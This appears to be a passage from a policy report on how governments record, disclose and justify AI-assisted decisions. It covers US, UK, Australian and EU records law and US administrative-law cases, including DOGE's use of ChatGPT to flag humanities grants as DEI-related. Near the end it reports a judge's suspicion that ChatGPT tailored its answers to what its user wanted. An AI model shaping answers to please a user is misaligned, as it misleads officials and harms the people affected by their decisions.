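The loss of the second draft is the most open to challenge. The draft fits the guidance's one-sentence definition of an intermediary record, but the underlying General Records Schedule 5.2 excludes records that an agency needs as evidence of its decision-making. Careful records officers could disagree about whether the uncut passage is needed as evidence or the signed briefing is enough.

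The National Archives' approach is reasonable for minor uses, such as an official asking a chatbot to fix the grammar of an email. Agencies have never had to keep every rough note, and keeping every trivial AI query would bury the important ones. But the approach is a poor fit for a tool that filters which options reach the secretary. The AI's first draft may be the only place where an option appeared, whereas a rough note usually contains what its author already thought.

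### Capture first, classify later

The US Department of the Army's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance with Records Management, Privacy Protection, and Freedom of Information* (2025), an August memorandum from its chief information officer, instructs the people who run AI systems to retain all user interactions, including prompts and outputs, as official records. They must also capture repeated attempts and feedback. One reason is that staff could use AI to get around records, privacy and disclosure rules on a large scale.

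The memorandum isn't entirely consistent, because it also tells the same people to decide which parts of each interaction qualify as records. The most sensible reading is that they should save everything first and classify it afterwards. The Army's system would then have saved the abandoned 14:05 prompt and the draft with three options, at least until somebody classified them. Under the National Archives' guidance, by contrast, whether a prompt counts as a record depends partly on whether somebody chose to save it.

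Experience with email favours automatic capture. *Declaration of Jason R. Baron* (Baron, 2026), a statement to a federal court by the National Archives' first director of litigation, describes how agencies once told staff to print emails or drag them into folders. Few complied, because it meant extra work throughout the day, especially for senior officials. Since 2014 the National Archives has offered agencies a policy called Capstone, under which software keeps all of designated senior officials' email permanently and everyone else's for up to seven years. More than 250 parts of the federal government have adopted it.

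In 2023 the National Archives extended Capstone to other electronic messages. An agency could apply the same idea to AI by automatically saving every prompt and draft that its senior officials and their briefing staff produce. Busy officials would then not have to decide whether each prompt might have historical value.

### The White House

A separate law, the Presidential Records Act of 1978, covers the president, the vice president and their staff, and contains all three duties. The president must ensure that official deliberations and decisions are adequately documented and that the records are preserved. The records normally open to public requests within five years of the president leaving office, although the president can restrict some categories, including confidential advice, for up to twelve. The Act covers electronic records, so it should apply to a chatbot conversation about official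 business.

In 2026 the government stopped accepting that the Presidential Records Act was valid. On 1 April the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of the Presidential Records Act* (2026) that Congress can regulate agencies it created but not the presidency, which the Constitution created, and that Congress can't demand presidential papers merely for posterity. The executive branch customarily treats the office's opinions as binding, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Authority to Regulate Presidential Recordkeeping*.

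The next day the White House counsel issued new guidance. It still told staff to preserve work-related material in any medium, but to keep text messages only if they were the sole record of a decision or action, or contained unique information. In one example, two staff members text about a plan the president has approved, and they needn't keep the texts because one of them has drafted an email documenting the approval. Baron objects that the email might not record who met the president and could later be deleted. Discarding intermediate AI drafts carries the same risk, because nobody can then check what the final version left out.

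Historians and campaign groups sued. In *American Historical Association v. Trump* (2026), Judge John Bates of the US District Court for the District of Columbia ruled on 20 May that the Act is probably constitutional. He reasoned that Congress can regulate federal property and pass laws that help the executive branch work accountably and efficiently. He also found a substantial risk that the White House was not fully complying with the Act for electronic records on personal devices, records the president or vice president create themselves, and records the president discards.

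Bates issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while the case continues. CBS News' *Judge orders White House staff to comply with presidential records law* reports that it took effect on 26 May and covers most White House staff, but not President Trump or Vice President Vance. Under the order, an adviser who asked a chatbot about a pending decision would have to preserve the conversation as a presidential record. The order wouldn't require the president to preserve the same conversation, although the Act would if it is valid.

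The judge said that staff must copy text messages from unofficial accounts to official ones within 20 days, according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Officials Must Comply with Presidential Records Act* (2026). Congress added that rule in 2014 with messages between people in mind, so it is unclear whether it covers a conversation with a chatbot.

The government appealed. Its only argument is that the whole Act is unconstitutional, according to American Oversight, one of the groups that sued (*Watchdogs, Historians Urge Appeals Court to Uphold Order Blocking Trump’s Evasion*, 2026). The groups reply that the government would have to show that the Act is invalid in every application, or that its invalid parts can't be separated from the rest. At the hearing on 16 October, appeals judges pressed the government's lawyer on where the president's authority over his own work documents would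 end (Law360, *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim*). NPR's *Do Americans own the president's papers?* (2026) notes that the case could reach the Supreme Court. News outlets had reported no appeals ruling by early December 2026.

### How a British minister's prompts became public

The best-known disclosure of a minister's AI use comes from Britain. In January 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, told PoliticsHome that he often used ChatGPT. *Copy of an FOI response about Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025), a page from his Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, links the resulting freedom of information request to Chris Stokel-Walker, whose story appeared in New Scientist.

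DSIT refused the first request, for Peter Kyle's complete ChatGPT history, on 11 February because his personal and official conversations were mixed together, and separating them would exceed the legal limit of £600, or 24 hours of work (*Export of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history*, 2025). The department suggested asking only for a plain text copy of the prompts and responses from his official role. It received a request in those words the same day and released the text on 11 March.

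DSIT's *Plain text copy of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025) contains seven questions and their answers. Kyle asked which podcasts he should appear on, which of them had the most listeners, and why small and medium-sized businesses were slow to adopt AI. He also asked for explanations of antimatter, quantum and digital inclusion (twice). The answer about businesses lists ten causes and suggests remedies such as government grants.

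The released text has no dates or model version, and doesn't show what Kyle did with any answer. A government spokesperson, quoted in The Independent's *Tech secretary asks ChatGPT for policy advice*, said ChatGPT did not replace the comprehensive advice he received from officials. That may well be true, but readers can't check it from the seven questions released. A decision record would at least show them whether the ten causes appeared in a later policy paper.

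Other requesters got less. In April DSIT (2025) refused a request for four other ministers' official prompts to ChatGPT and other AI systems because its searches had found too much material to sort. The same day DSIT (2025) told someone else that the department's other ministers had not used ChatGPT in an official capacity. The two replies may be consistent, since the first request covered more tools, but they don't show which tools those ministers had used.

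On 6 May 2026 the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), announced new guidance in *New guidance to support public authorities dealing with AI-generated FOI requests* (2026). Most of the guidance, *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence*, helps authorities handle requests that members of the public write with AI. It also explains that when staff use AI for work, freedom of information law covers both the prompts and the output, provided the authority holds them. If a tool saves past conversations, the authority must search those conversations when a request covers them. Inaccurate output isn't exempt from disclosure.

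For the stockpile briefing, this could cover more than the American guidance does. A requester could ask for the abandoned prompt and the draft with three options even though nobody relied on them, but an exemption for internal advice might still block their release. The department treated the official part of Kyle's ChatGPT history as information that he held on its behalf, so it did not have to be in a departmental filing system.

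The main weakness of the disclosure duty is that it covers only information the authority holds. The ICO tells authorities to move official AI material into a corporate records system and set retention periods, but a requester can't obtain a conversation that no longer existed when the request arrived. In December 2025, the ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2025) rejected a complaint about a request for information on ChatGPT use, because the Commissioner accepted that the Home Office probably held no such information. The public can't learn from such a finding whether officials never used ChatGPT or used it and kept no record.

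### Australia's risk-based approach

Australia defines records more broadly. Under the National Archives of Australia's *Information management for records created using Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies*, AI-generated content that an agency creates or receives is a Commonwealth record. The agency decides how long to keep it based on its value and the risks involved.

Most AI drafts and prompts have little value by this standard. For example, an agency can destroy a rough transcript of a routine meeting once it has filed the formal minutes. But it must keep an output that supports an important or sensitive document, or that staff rely on to make a decision, if the output contributed significantly to the final document or shows how the decision was made. It may also need to keep the prompts and source data, clearly linked to the output.

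The stockpile decision would almost certainly qualify, so an Australian department should keep the second draft and probably the prompt behind it. It might still delete the first draft, because agencies may destroy output they created only for reference and didn't use in the final document. The half release could disappear from the record here too.

The National Archives of Australia says that if an agency can't keep the prompts and inputs its own risk assessment calls for, it may need to consider whether to use AI for that task at all. A health department could apply this test before signing a contract with a supplier that won't hand over the search ranking. But the approach depends on officials recognising a high-risk matter early. A department that classified the stockpile question as routine in December could have deleted the important evidence before the shortage made the news.

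### Reasons that nobody has to write

The American records laws come closest to requiring officials to record their reasons. Under their policies on AI material, agencies must document how officials form and carry out basic policies and decisions, including substantive decisions reached orally. If the secretary approved the release in a corridor, somebody would have to write that down. But the note could read "The secretary approved full release on 14 January" with the briefing attached, and the National Archives' AI guidance doesn't call for any record of why the secretary believed the briefing.

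The Department of the Army requires a written rationale for classifying a prompt as a record, but not for following the AI's advice. Australian agencies must keep records of the reasoning behind decisions. When AI is built into a system that makes or drives decisions, they must also document, as far as possible, how it reached its results. Neither rule requires an official to explain why they trusted a particular output. Britain's freedom of information law gives people access only to information that already exists, so a requester can't use it to make a minister write an explanation.

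Other laws may require reasons, especially when someone challenges a decision in court. Under the records rules alone, a department might save every prompt and still have no record of the hospital directors' call that helped persuade the minister.

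## What does the EU AI Act require deployers to log?

The EU AI Act requires deployers of high-risk AI systems to keep the system-generated logs they control for at least six months. Deployers are the organisations that use the systems, as distinct from the providers that supply them. The duty starts in December 2027 at the earliest. It generally won't apply to a minister who asks a general chatbot for a policy briefing, because the Act doesn't treat that use as high-risk.

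### Who has to do what

The AI Act's current wording, as set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), divides logging duties between the provider and the deployer.

| Article | Who must act | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build a system that can record events automatically |
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can oversee, override and stop it |
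| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months, monitor the system and assign competent people to oversee it |
| 27 | Public bodies and some private deployers | Assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use |
| 86 | Deployer | On request, explain the system's role in a decision to a person it seriously affects |

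Under Article 12, the log must help people notice when the system becomes dangerous or changes substantially. It must also help the provider monitor the system after sale and the deployer monitor it during use. For most systems, the article doesn't list what the log must contain.

Articles 19 and 26 both require logs to be kept for at least six months, or longer if that is "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system.

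A deployer that has reason to think a system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights must tell the provider or distributor and the authorities, and stop using the system. This duty at least gives deployers a reason to read the logs they store.

Under Article 14, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output and disregard that output. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on the output, particularly when the system provides information or recommendations for human decisions. A provider might meet this last requirement with little more than an on-screen warning, which could still help, as a warning about errors did in the recruitment experiment. But Article 14 doesn't require anyone to record why they agreed with the system.

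The assessment under Article 27 describes how the deployer will use the system, whom it may harm and how people will oversee it. An auditor could compare the assessment with the log, though the Act doesn't require anyone to do so. If the deployer promised that a caseworker would review every refusal, and the log shows the same caseworker confirming refusals four seconds apart, the review probably isn't happening.

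Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. It doesn't entitle them to see the log, although the deployer may need the log to explain the decision accurately. The article sets no deadline for requests, so one may arrive after the deployer has deleted the log. Data protection law contains a related right.

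### Stricter rules for facial recognition

The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance without their active involvement, for instance by comparing faces in a railway station with a watchlist. The log must contain at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input data that led to a match and the identity of the people who verified the result.

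The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. EU or national law can waive this rule as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can lead to arrest or deportation.

The word "separately" matters, because two officers who look at a match together may simply reassure each other.

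Police who use AI to search recorded footage for a particular suspect generally need authorisation, beforehand or within 48 hours, from a judge or another authority whose decision is binding. They must document each use in the police file and report on their use of these systems every year.

Even for these systems, the log records who checked a match but not why they believed it was correct. It also doesn't have to contain the input data from searches that found no match, so an investigator who suspects that the system missed someone may have no data to test.

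### When the duties start

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties. According to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026. The rules for high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as scoring benefit claims. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the Act, gives the delays as 16 and 12 months respectively.

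None of the regulation's 43 amendments to the Act changes the wording of Articles 12, 14, 19, 26 or 86. Article 86 will probably have little effect before December 2027. It isn't itself postponed, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems don't apply yet.

Some products may end up with lighter logging duties. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where product law already gives equal protection, and it can then limit the matching duties in Articles 12, 14 and 19 of the AI Act, but not those in Article 26. For machinery, the amendment instead moves most of the requirements for AI in machines into machinery law. The Commission must carry over provisions including Articles 12, 14 and 19, but Article 26 is not among them, so a factory that uses such a machine may have no duty to keep the machine's logs.

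If a provider put a system on the market before the new dates, the Act applies to it only after a significant change in its design. Older systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The relevant date is when the provider first put that type and model on the market, so a public body could buy a copy in 2029 and still have until August 2030.

### A benefits office and a health minister

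Suppose a city's benefits office uses an AI system that scores applications for housing support and recommends which to refuse. This system is high-risk because Annex III includes AI that public authorities use to assess people's eligibility for essential benefits. A provider can claim an exemption for a system that poses no significant risk, such as one that only does preparatory work. The exemption isn't available for systems that profile people, and scoring applicants almost always involves profiling.

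Once the duties apply, the office will have to keep the logs it controls, assess the system's effect on fundamental rights, tell applicants that it uses the system, and assign trained people to oversee it.

Suppose the health minister with the antiviral stockpile works in an EU country and asks a general chatbot whether to release the drug. Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The last area includes AI meant to influence how people vote and AI that helps judges research and interpret facts and law, so a judge's research assistant is usually high-risk. The minister's chatbot usually isn't, because none of the listed uses is policy advice to ministers.

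The health department is still a deployer, so it must take measures to support its staff's AI literacy. But the Act doesn't require it to keep the prompt, the answer or any log.

Most of the uses in Annex III involve assessing a particular person, such as an applicant, a worker or a suspect. Releasing the stockpile affects far more people than one housing decision, but the chatbot hasn't assessed any of them individually. Although the list makes sense as a way to protect individuals from unfair treatment, it's a poor guide to which AI advice matters most.

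A small change in how the department uses the chatbot could bring it under the rules. If officials asked it to score patients and decide who was eligible for the drug, that would probably count as evaluating eligibility for an essential health service. Under Article 25, an organisation that changes the purpose of a general system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties, so the department would have to ensure that the chatbot could log events. The chatbot's developer wouldn't have to hand over documentation to help if it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

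The Act also excludes AI systems in so far as people use them exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A defence minister who used a purpose-built system to plan the supply of the drug to troops would therefore be outside the whole Act, not just the rules for high-risk systems. The health minister doesn't need this exclusion, and can't rely on it because protecting civilians from influenza isn't normally a defence purpose.

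Closing this gap would probably take new legislation. The Commission can add uses to Annex III, but only within the eight existing areas, and ministerial advice doesn't clearly belong in any of them. Even then, the exclusion for systems that governments use only for defence would leave out some of the most consequential briefings.

### What the logs would show

Suppose that in March 2028 the benefits system scores an application from Ms Novak and recommends refusal, and a caseworker refuses it 40 seconds later. The log might show the time, the system version, the input data, the score and whether the caseworker overrode the recommendation. It wouldn't show whether the caseworker had read Ms Novak's letter explaining that she had just lost her job.

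Technical standards will probably determine much of what the logs must contain. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a draft European standard on logging, defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct how a system was functioning. The reconstruction must be good enough for an authority or the provider to verify that the system matched the version sold and stayed within its intended purpose. This definition does not require users to have read anything before accepting a recommendation.

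The draft refers to an international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, for much of the technical detail. According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a draft of that standard called for logs of error codes, failed operations, recovery steps, times and, where privacy permits, user identities. Human interventions would also trigger logging, so if a caseworker overrides a refusal, the log should include it.

If a caseworker accepts 398 of 400 recommendations, usually within a minute, a supervisor has good reason to check for automation bias. But the system might be right nearly every time, so the supervisor would need to examine a sample of the files.

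The Act doesn't require the deployer to add the caseworker's reasons to the log. Any duty on the office to give reasons comes from other EU or national law. Articles 12, 19 and 26 don't require a tamper-evident log either, though CEN's draft has a clause on protecting logs.

Neither logging standard was ready by the summer of 2026. Adam Leon Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reported in June that the international standard had become a final draft and the European one had reached its enquiry stage, when national standards bodies can comment. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) still listed both as under development in July, along with the European standard on human oversight. CEN plans to publish its logging standard on 30 May 2027, about six months before the first duties start.

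Companies don't have to follow the standards, but doing so can make it easier to show compliance. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews a published standard against the Act. If the standard passes, the Commission submits its reference to the EU's Official Journal, and systems that follow the standard are then presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers.

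CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that, to save time, the European standards bodies have decided to let an AI standard skip the final vote if the enquiry result is positive. Comments from the enquiry would then wait for the next version. If this happens with the logging standard, anyone who wants it to include reasons or prompts may not see a change before the duties start.

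### When six months is too short

The office must keep Ms Novak's log for at least six months, until 3 September 2028. If she requests an internal review in April, the office rejects the request in August and a court hears her case in November, the office may have deleted the log before the hearing. The Act doesn't settle whether the office could rely on having met the minimum or whether, as Ms Novak could argue, six months isn't "appropriate" for a system whose decisions people can challenge in court.

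She might not have even that argument, because the office has until August 2030 to comply if the system was on the market before December 2027 and its design hasn't changed significantly. Until then, the Act wouldn't require any log of her case.

A provider must keep its technical documentation for ten years after putting a system on the market. An inquiry in 2032 could therefore study the system's design, but might find no record of how it handled a particular application.

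If a system could cause irreversible harm, CEN's draft standard would require its logs to be kept until the harm can be identified and attributed. Losing a home might count as irreversible harm, since the draft's definition of harm includes interference with fundamental rights.

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation may keep data that identifies people only for as long as it needs the data for its purpose. The AI Act does not change this rule, and Article 26 allows data protection law to require a period shorter than the six-month minimum.

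The benefits office has a good argument for keeping each log until the appeal period and any court case have ended. It would be harder to justify keeping every applicant's income and family details for ten years in case a journalist asks about the system. The office could store the personal details separately and delete them when the appeal period ends, while keeping the version history, settings and error reports for longer.

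These limits matter less for the stockpile briefing, which contains little personal data apart from the names of officials and the two hospital directors. A health department would struggle to justify deleting the rest of the record under the GDPR.

### Logs under someone else's control

The benefits office controls the logs if it runs the system on its own servers, but the provider may hold them if the office rents the system as an online service. In that case, the provider must keep the logs for at least six months and give authorities access on request. Osborne Clarke's text contains no equivalent right of access for the deployer, although the system's instructions must, where relevant, describe how deployers can collect, store and interpret logs.

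The provider may have built its system on another company's model. Details such as the exact prompt and model version might then be on that company's servers. The two companies must agree in writing on the information the provider needs to comply with the Act, but that may be less than a court needs to examine one refusal. The office should therefore negotiate a contractual right to copies of the logs before it buys the system.

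A national equality body can ask the authority that supervises AI systems for documents, and where necessary that authority must request them from the provider or the office. Ms Novak can complain to the supervising authority, but she can't request documents this way.

### The argument over the delay

The European Union justifies the delay in the regulation's recitals. It says that late standards and late national supervisory arrangements had made compliance more burdensome than expected, and that keeping the August 2026 date risked a significant and unjustified rise in costs. The Commission had pressed for the "long-overdue" standards at a meeting in November 2025, according to CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*.

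Many businesses wanted a longer delay. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, asked for a two-year pause. Their concern about standards was reasonable, because a company that builds its logging before the standard exists may have to rebuild it.

The amendment also lightens some duties. A deployer can now refer to its data protection assessment instead of repeating the material in its fundamental rights assessment. Smaller companies can use simpler technical documentation. Deployers must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient. According to the recitals, the old literacy duty didn't suit every organisation and was a particular burden on smaller companies.

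The *Digital Omnibus on AI* guide states that the amendment rolled back nothing already in force. That seems too generous, because the amendment weakened an AI literacy duty that had applied since February 2025. The change could increase automation bias, since an official who doesn't know how a system fails is less likely to notice when it does. Article 26 will still require the people who oversee high-risk systems to have competence and training.

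In November 2025 more than 100 civil society groups and trade unions opposed the wider package of digital reforms, calling it a rollback of people's rights. One argument against the delay is that public bodies already use systems like the benefits office's, and people refused benefits in the meantime have no claim to a log under the Act. The rule for older systems also gives providers a reason to sell a system before December 2027 and then leave its design unchanged.

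The case for delay is much stronger for some duties than others. Knowing the standard first helps a provider that must prove a whole system complies, but a benefits office doesn't need a standard to stop deleting the logs its system already produces. Legislators could have kept the original date for the duty to keep logs and postponed the rest.

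## Can such a record satisfy the duty to give reasons in United States law?

A decision record can satisfy the duty if it contains reasons that the authorised official adopted when deciding, and if those reasons are lawful and fit the evidence. The log helps to prove what the agency considered, but it can't supply the reasons. A model's reasoning becomes the agency's only when an authorised official adopts it, and the agency must then defend any mistakes in that reasoning.

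### What courts require

American records laws don't require officials to explain why they believed an AI briefing, but a lawsuit can force them to. The duty to give reasons comes mainly from the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946, which governs how federal agencies make decisions. It requires courts to set aside agency action that is "arbitrary" or "capricious", and the Supreme Court has derived a duty to explain from those words. The APA doesn't cover the president, and courts can't use it to review choices that a law leaves entirely to an agency's discretion. A court might therefore dismiss a lawsuit over an antiviral stockpile before reading the rationale.

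*Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) is the leading case on what an explanation must contain. The Transportation Department had told carmakers to fit either airbags or automatic seat belts. When it became clear that nearly all of them would choose belts, most of which people could detach, the department dropped the requirement. The Supreme Court held that this was arbitrary, partly because the department had never considered requiring airbags alone. An agency has to examine the relevant data and explain how the facts led to its choice. It fails if it relies on factors that Congress didn't intend it to consider, ignores an important aspect of the problem, contradicts its own evidence, or gives an explanation too implausible to be attributed to expertise.

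A court also judges an agency only on the grounds the agency gave when it acted. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the Securities and Exchange Commission had based an order on earlier court decisions that didn't support it. The Supreme Court refused to uphold the order on different grounds the commission raised during the lawsuit. The commission later reached the same result with better reasons, and the Court upheld it in 1947. If somebody sued over the stockpile, government lawyers couldn't defend the decision with a stronger case for release that a model wrote afterward.

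*Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971) concerned a motorway through a park in Memphis. The transportation secretary had approved it without giving reasons, and the government offered sworn statements written for the lawsuit instead. The Supreme Court required the administrative record, meaning the material before the secretary when he made the decision. It added that a court may have to question an official who left no reasons from that time. If the official did record reasons at the time, a challenger needs strong evidence of bad faith or improper behaviour before the official can be questioned.

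The Morgan cases, a long dispute over fees at the Kansas City stockyards, concern how closely an official must study the evidence. In 1936 the Supreme Court held that "the one who decides must hear", so the agriculture secretary had to consider the evidence himself, although his staff could sift and analyse it. In 1941 it held that the challengers should not have been allowed to question him about how he had studied the file and whom he had consulted. Officials have a duty to consider the evidence, but courts rarely check whether they did. The 1936 case rested on a law that required a full hearing, so its rule may apply less strictly to a decision like the stockpile release.

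Even a reasonable explanation fails if it isn't the real one. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the commerce secretary said he was adding a citizenship question to the census to help enforce voting rights law. The evidence showed that he had wanted the question long before, and that his staff had gone looking for another department to request it. The Supreme Court found the stated reason contrived and sent the decision back. The Court accepted that officials may have unstated reasons alongside a genuine stated one.

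### The stockpile record before a judge

Suppose again that a US health secretary released the antiviral stockpile and documented the decision in the record described earlier, and that a court agreed to review the decision.

| Case | What would help the secretary | What a challenger could point to |
|---|---|---|
| *State Farm* | The rationale explains why the secretary rejected a half release. | It doesn't mention drug resistance. |
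| *Chenery* | The secretary wrote the rationale two minutes before signing. | Lawyers can't now add that the secretary weighed the resistance bulletin and discounted it. |
| *Overton Park* | The file holds copies of all twelve documents the model received. | The hospital directors' telephone call appears only in the rationale. |
| The Morgan cases | The secretary opened the briefing and wrote the reasons personally. | The secretary opened none of the sources. |
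| *Department of Commerce* | The directors can confirm that they called. | Any message showing that the secretary had already promised a release for another reason. |

The failure to mention resistance is the most serious problem. Whether an antiviral still works is clearly an important aspect of the decision to distribute it, and a paper copy of the bulletin was in the secretary's folder. The secretary's best defence would be that the error was harmless, since the APA requires courts to consider whether a mistake mattered. This defence would be easier to argue if the bulletin reported resistance in only a few samples.

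The model's briefing could help only as far as the secretary adopted it. Officials have long been able to adopt a staff memo as their own reasons, and the APA has no rule about who or what must write the first draft. But the secretary distrusted the hospital forecast, so the government couldn't rely on the briefing's argument from that forecast.

### The humanities grants

Judge McMahon, a federal judge in New York, examined AI-written reasons in detail in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. On 7 May 2026 the judge ruled that the government had unlawfully cancelled more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million.

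The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) pays for research, archives and museum projects. Outside experts normally review each application, staff and an advisory council make recommendations, and the chair decides. In early 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). NEH staff went through the grants made since January 2021 and rated their connection to DEI and related subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable.

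On 12 March 2025 Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh met the leaders of the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH). They worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House body created that year to cut spending, and neither had experience in government or in running grants. Fox had already searched NEH's grant descriptions for words such as "gay", "tribal" and "melting pot", and sorted grants into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

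Fox then gave ChatGPT the short description of each grant that staff had marked as not applicable, with a standard prompt that began, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He asked for a factual answer of under 120 characters, starting with "Yes" or "No" and followed by a brief explanation. Fox didn't define DEI for ChatGPT and was unsure how it interpreted the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

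The explanations went into a spreadsheet column headed "DEI Rationale". According to ChatGPT, restoring the oldest building in Albany related to DEI because it celebrated the architecture and culture of the Dutch colonial period. ChatGPT also linked an edition of ancient Roman laws to DEI because the edition "contributes to understanding Roman history and law". For a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes, ChatGPT summarised the project and added "#DEI".

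Nobody told Michael McDonald, NEH's acting chair, that ChatGPT had written these rationales. He later testified that he didn't consider AI an appropriate tool for choosing grants to cancel, and he disagreed with several of the rationales when lawyers showed them to him. On 1 April he asked DOGE to spare any grant whose rationale showed no DEI component, but added, "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation.

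DOGE wrote the cancellation letters, put McDonald's name at the bottom and sent them from addresses outside NEH. McDonald had only allowed the use of his name. One version of the letter told recipients that their grant no longer served the agency's priorities and failed to comply with its terms. DOGE hadn't checked whether any recipient had broken the terms. The letter mentioned neither DEI nor ChatGPT. Only about 40 grants from the Biden years remained.

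### What the prompts and spreadsheets revealed

The government first submitted 27 documents as the administrative record, and none of them showed who had chosen the grants, how they had done it, or that AI had played a part. In December 2025 McMahon ruled that this wasn't the whole record, which has to include everything the decision-makers considered "directly or indirectly". She ordered the government to complete it and allowed the plaintiffs to gather evidence. The government then produced about 3,700 more documents.

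The prompt allowed the judge to identify the test DOGE had applied. "Relate at all" is a very low threshold, and it has nothing to do with a project's scholarly merit or whether the recipient had complied with the grant's terms.

The spreadsheet had each description next to ChatGPT's answer, so she could check whether the answer followed from the description, and often it didn't. She could also check whether a person had ever corrected the tool. Fox called ChatGPT's answers an "intermediary step", but neither he nor the government could name a grant that he had kept because he disagreed with ChatGPT.

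The emails showed who had made the decision, and testimony filled the remaining gaps. None of the documents would have revealed that McDonald was unaware of ChatGPT's role, but a decision record that logged who saw what, and when, might have.

A saved prompt, a spreadsheet and some emails were enough without hashes or signatures, because nobody disputed that they were genuine. The judge identified the tool only as ChatGPT, and her conclusions didn't depend on the model version.

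She suspected that ChatGPT had tailored its answers to what Fox wanted, but she couldn't settle the question. If the record had identified the version of ChatGPT, an investigator could test this by asking the same version whether each project is *unrelated* to DEI. If it answered yes to both this question and the original one for hundreds of grants, the wording of the prompt was producing the answers.

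### What the court decided

The ruling rests on three grounds. First, the cancellations violated the First Amendment because they punished private scholars and institutions for the viewpoints in their work. Second, they violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. ABC News' *Judge says DOGE grant terminations are unlawful and 'troubling'* (2026) reports the judge's finding that DOGE "blatantly used" race, gender and other protected characteristics. Third, DOGE had no legal authority to cancel the grants, because Congress had given NEH's chair power over its funding.

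McMahon didn't decide whether the grant cancellations were arbitrary and capricious, though some of the plaintiffs had also made that claim. In 2025 the Supreme Court had issued two emergency orders suggesting that APA claims over cancelled grants may belong in the court that hears contract disputes with the government, and these plaintiffs conceded that the orders seemed to block their claim. The case therefore doesn't settle whether a ChatGPT rationale can meet the APA's duty to explain.

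The December ruling on the administrative record did apply the APA, so it is more directly relevant to decision records. It implies that when AI has helped select what an agency acts on, the record should include evidence of that. Both rulings come from one district court, so they don't bind other judges, and any appeal would go to the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit.

The government also argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any discrimination. McMahon replied that DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt, set the criterion and adopted the answers, so ChatGPT's classifications were the government's own. Her reasoning would apply to any agency that adopts AI-written reasons without checking them.

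A genuine reason may still not be good enough. One grant supported a documentary about Jewish women forced into slave labour during the Holocaust. Fox testified that he agreed with ChatGPT about this grant because the film amplified "marginalized" female voices. He had adopted that reason and stated it openly, but it was unconstitutional, so even a complete record could not have made the decision lawful.

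### Can a model's reasons support a rule?

Legal scholars have mostly debated a different use of AI, in which an agency relies on a model to write a regulation. Coglianese's *AI, Taxi Drivers, and Administrative Law* uses the national limit on ozone in the air as an example. ChatGPT will confidently recommend lowering the limit from 70 parts per billion to 60 and give plausible reasons, but the head of the Environmental Protection Agency couldn't base a rule on that answer alone. The agency would have to review the health evidence, compare alternatives (including the current limit) and explain its choice.

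Coglianese thinks an agency may rely on an AI tool if it can show that the tool performs a task better than people do, and that deliberately refusing to use such a tool would almost certainly be arbitrary. But showing that a tool performs better requires many similar cases with known answers. An agency can measure the error rate of a tool that sorts public comments, but nobody can count how often a model gets the national ozone limit right, because the agency sets only one.

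Part of his argument depends on what models can do. He writes that chatbots predict probable words and don't compare the consequences of different policies. A model that runs calculations on real data could produce such a comparison, possibly a good one. His point about validation would still hold, because the agency would have to check that particular comparison instead of citing the model's general reliability. The health secretary would have to do the same, since the stockpile decision is also close to unique.

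In *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, Ascher and Lewis ask how much human involvement the law requires. Courts already expect agencies to explain the assumptions and defend the methods behind the mathematical models they use. Ascher and Lewis conclude that an agency using a language model to make rules must explain how it chose and prompted the model, how it checked the output, and why it considers the results reliable. Most of that information is in a decision record or in the documents a good record points to.

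They also argue that an official who merely approves a model's choice has failed to deliberate. Their example is a DOGE plan for repealing federal regulations in bulk, which allowed 12 minutes for a person to review each AI-generated proposal. The health secretary also took 12 minutes, opening the stockpile briefing at 18:40 and signing at 18:52. The comparison is a little unfair, because the secretary had other information and wrote an independent reason. But a challenger could get that number from the access log without questioning the secretary, which the Morgan cases discourage, and courts will have to decide whether to consider it.

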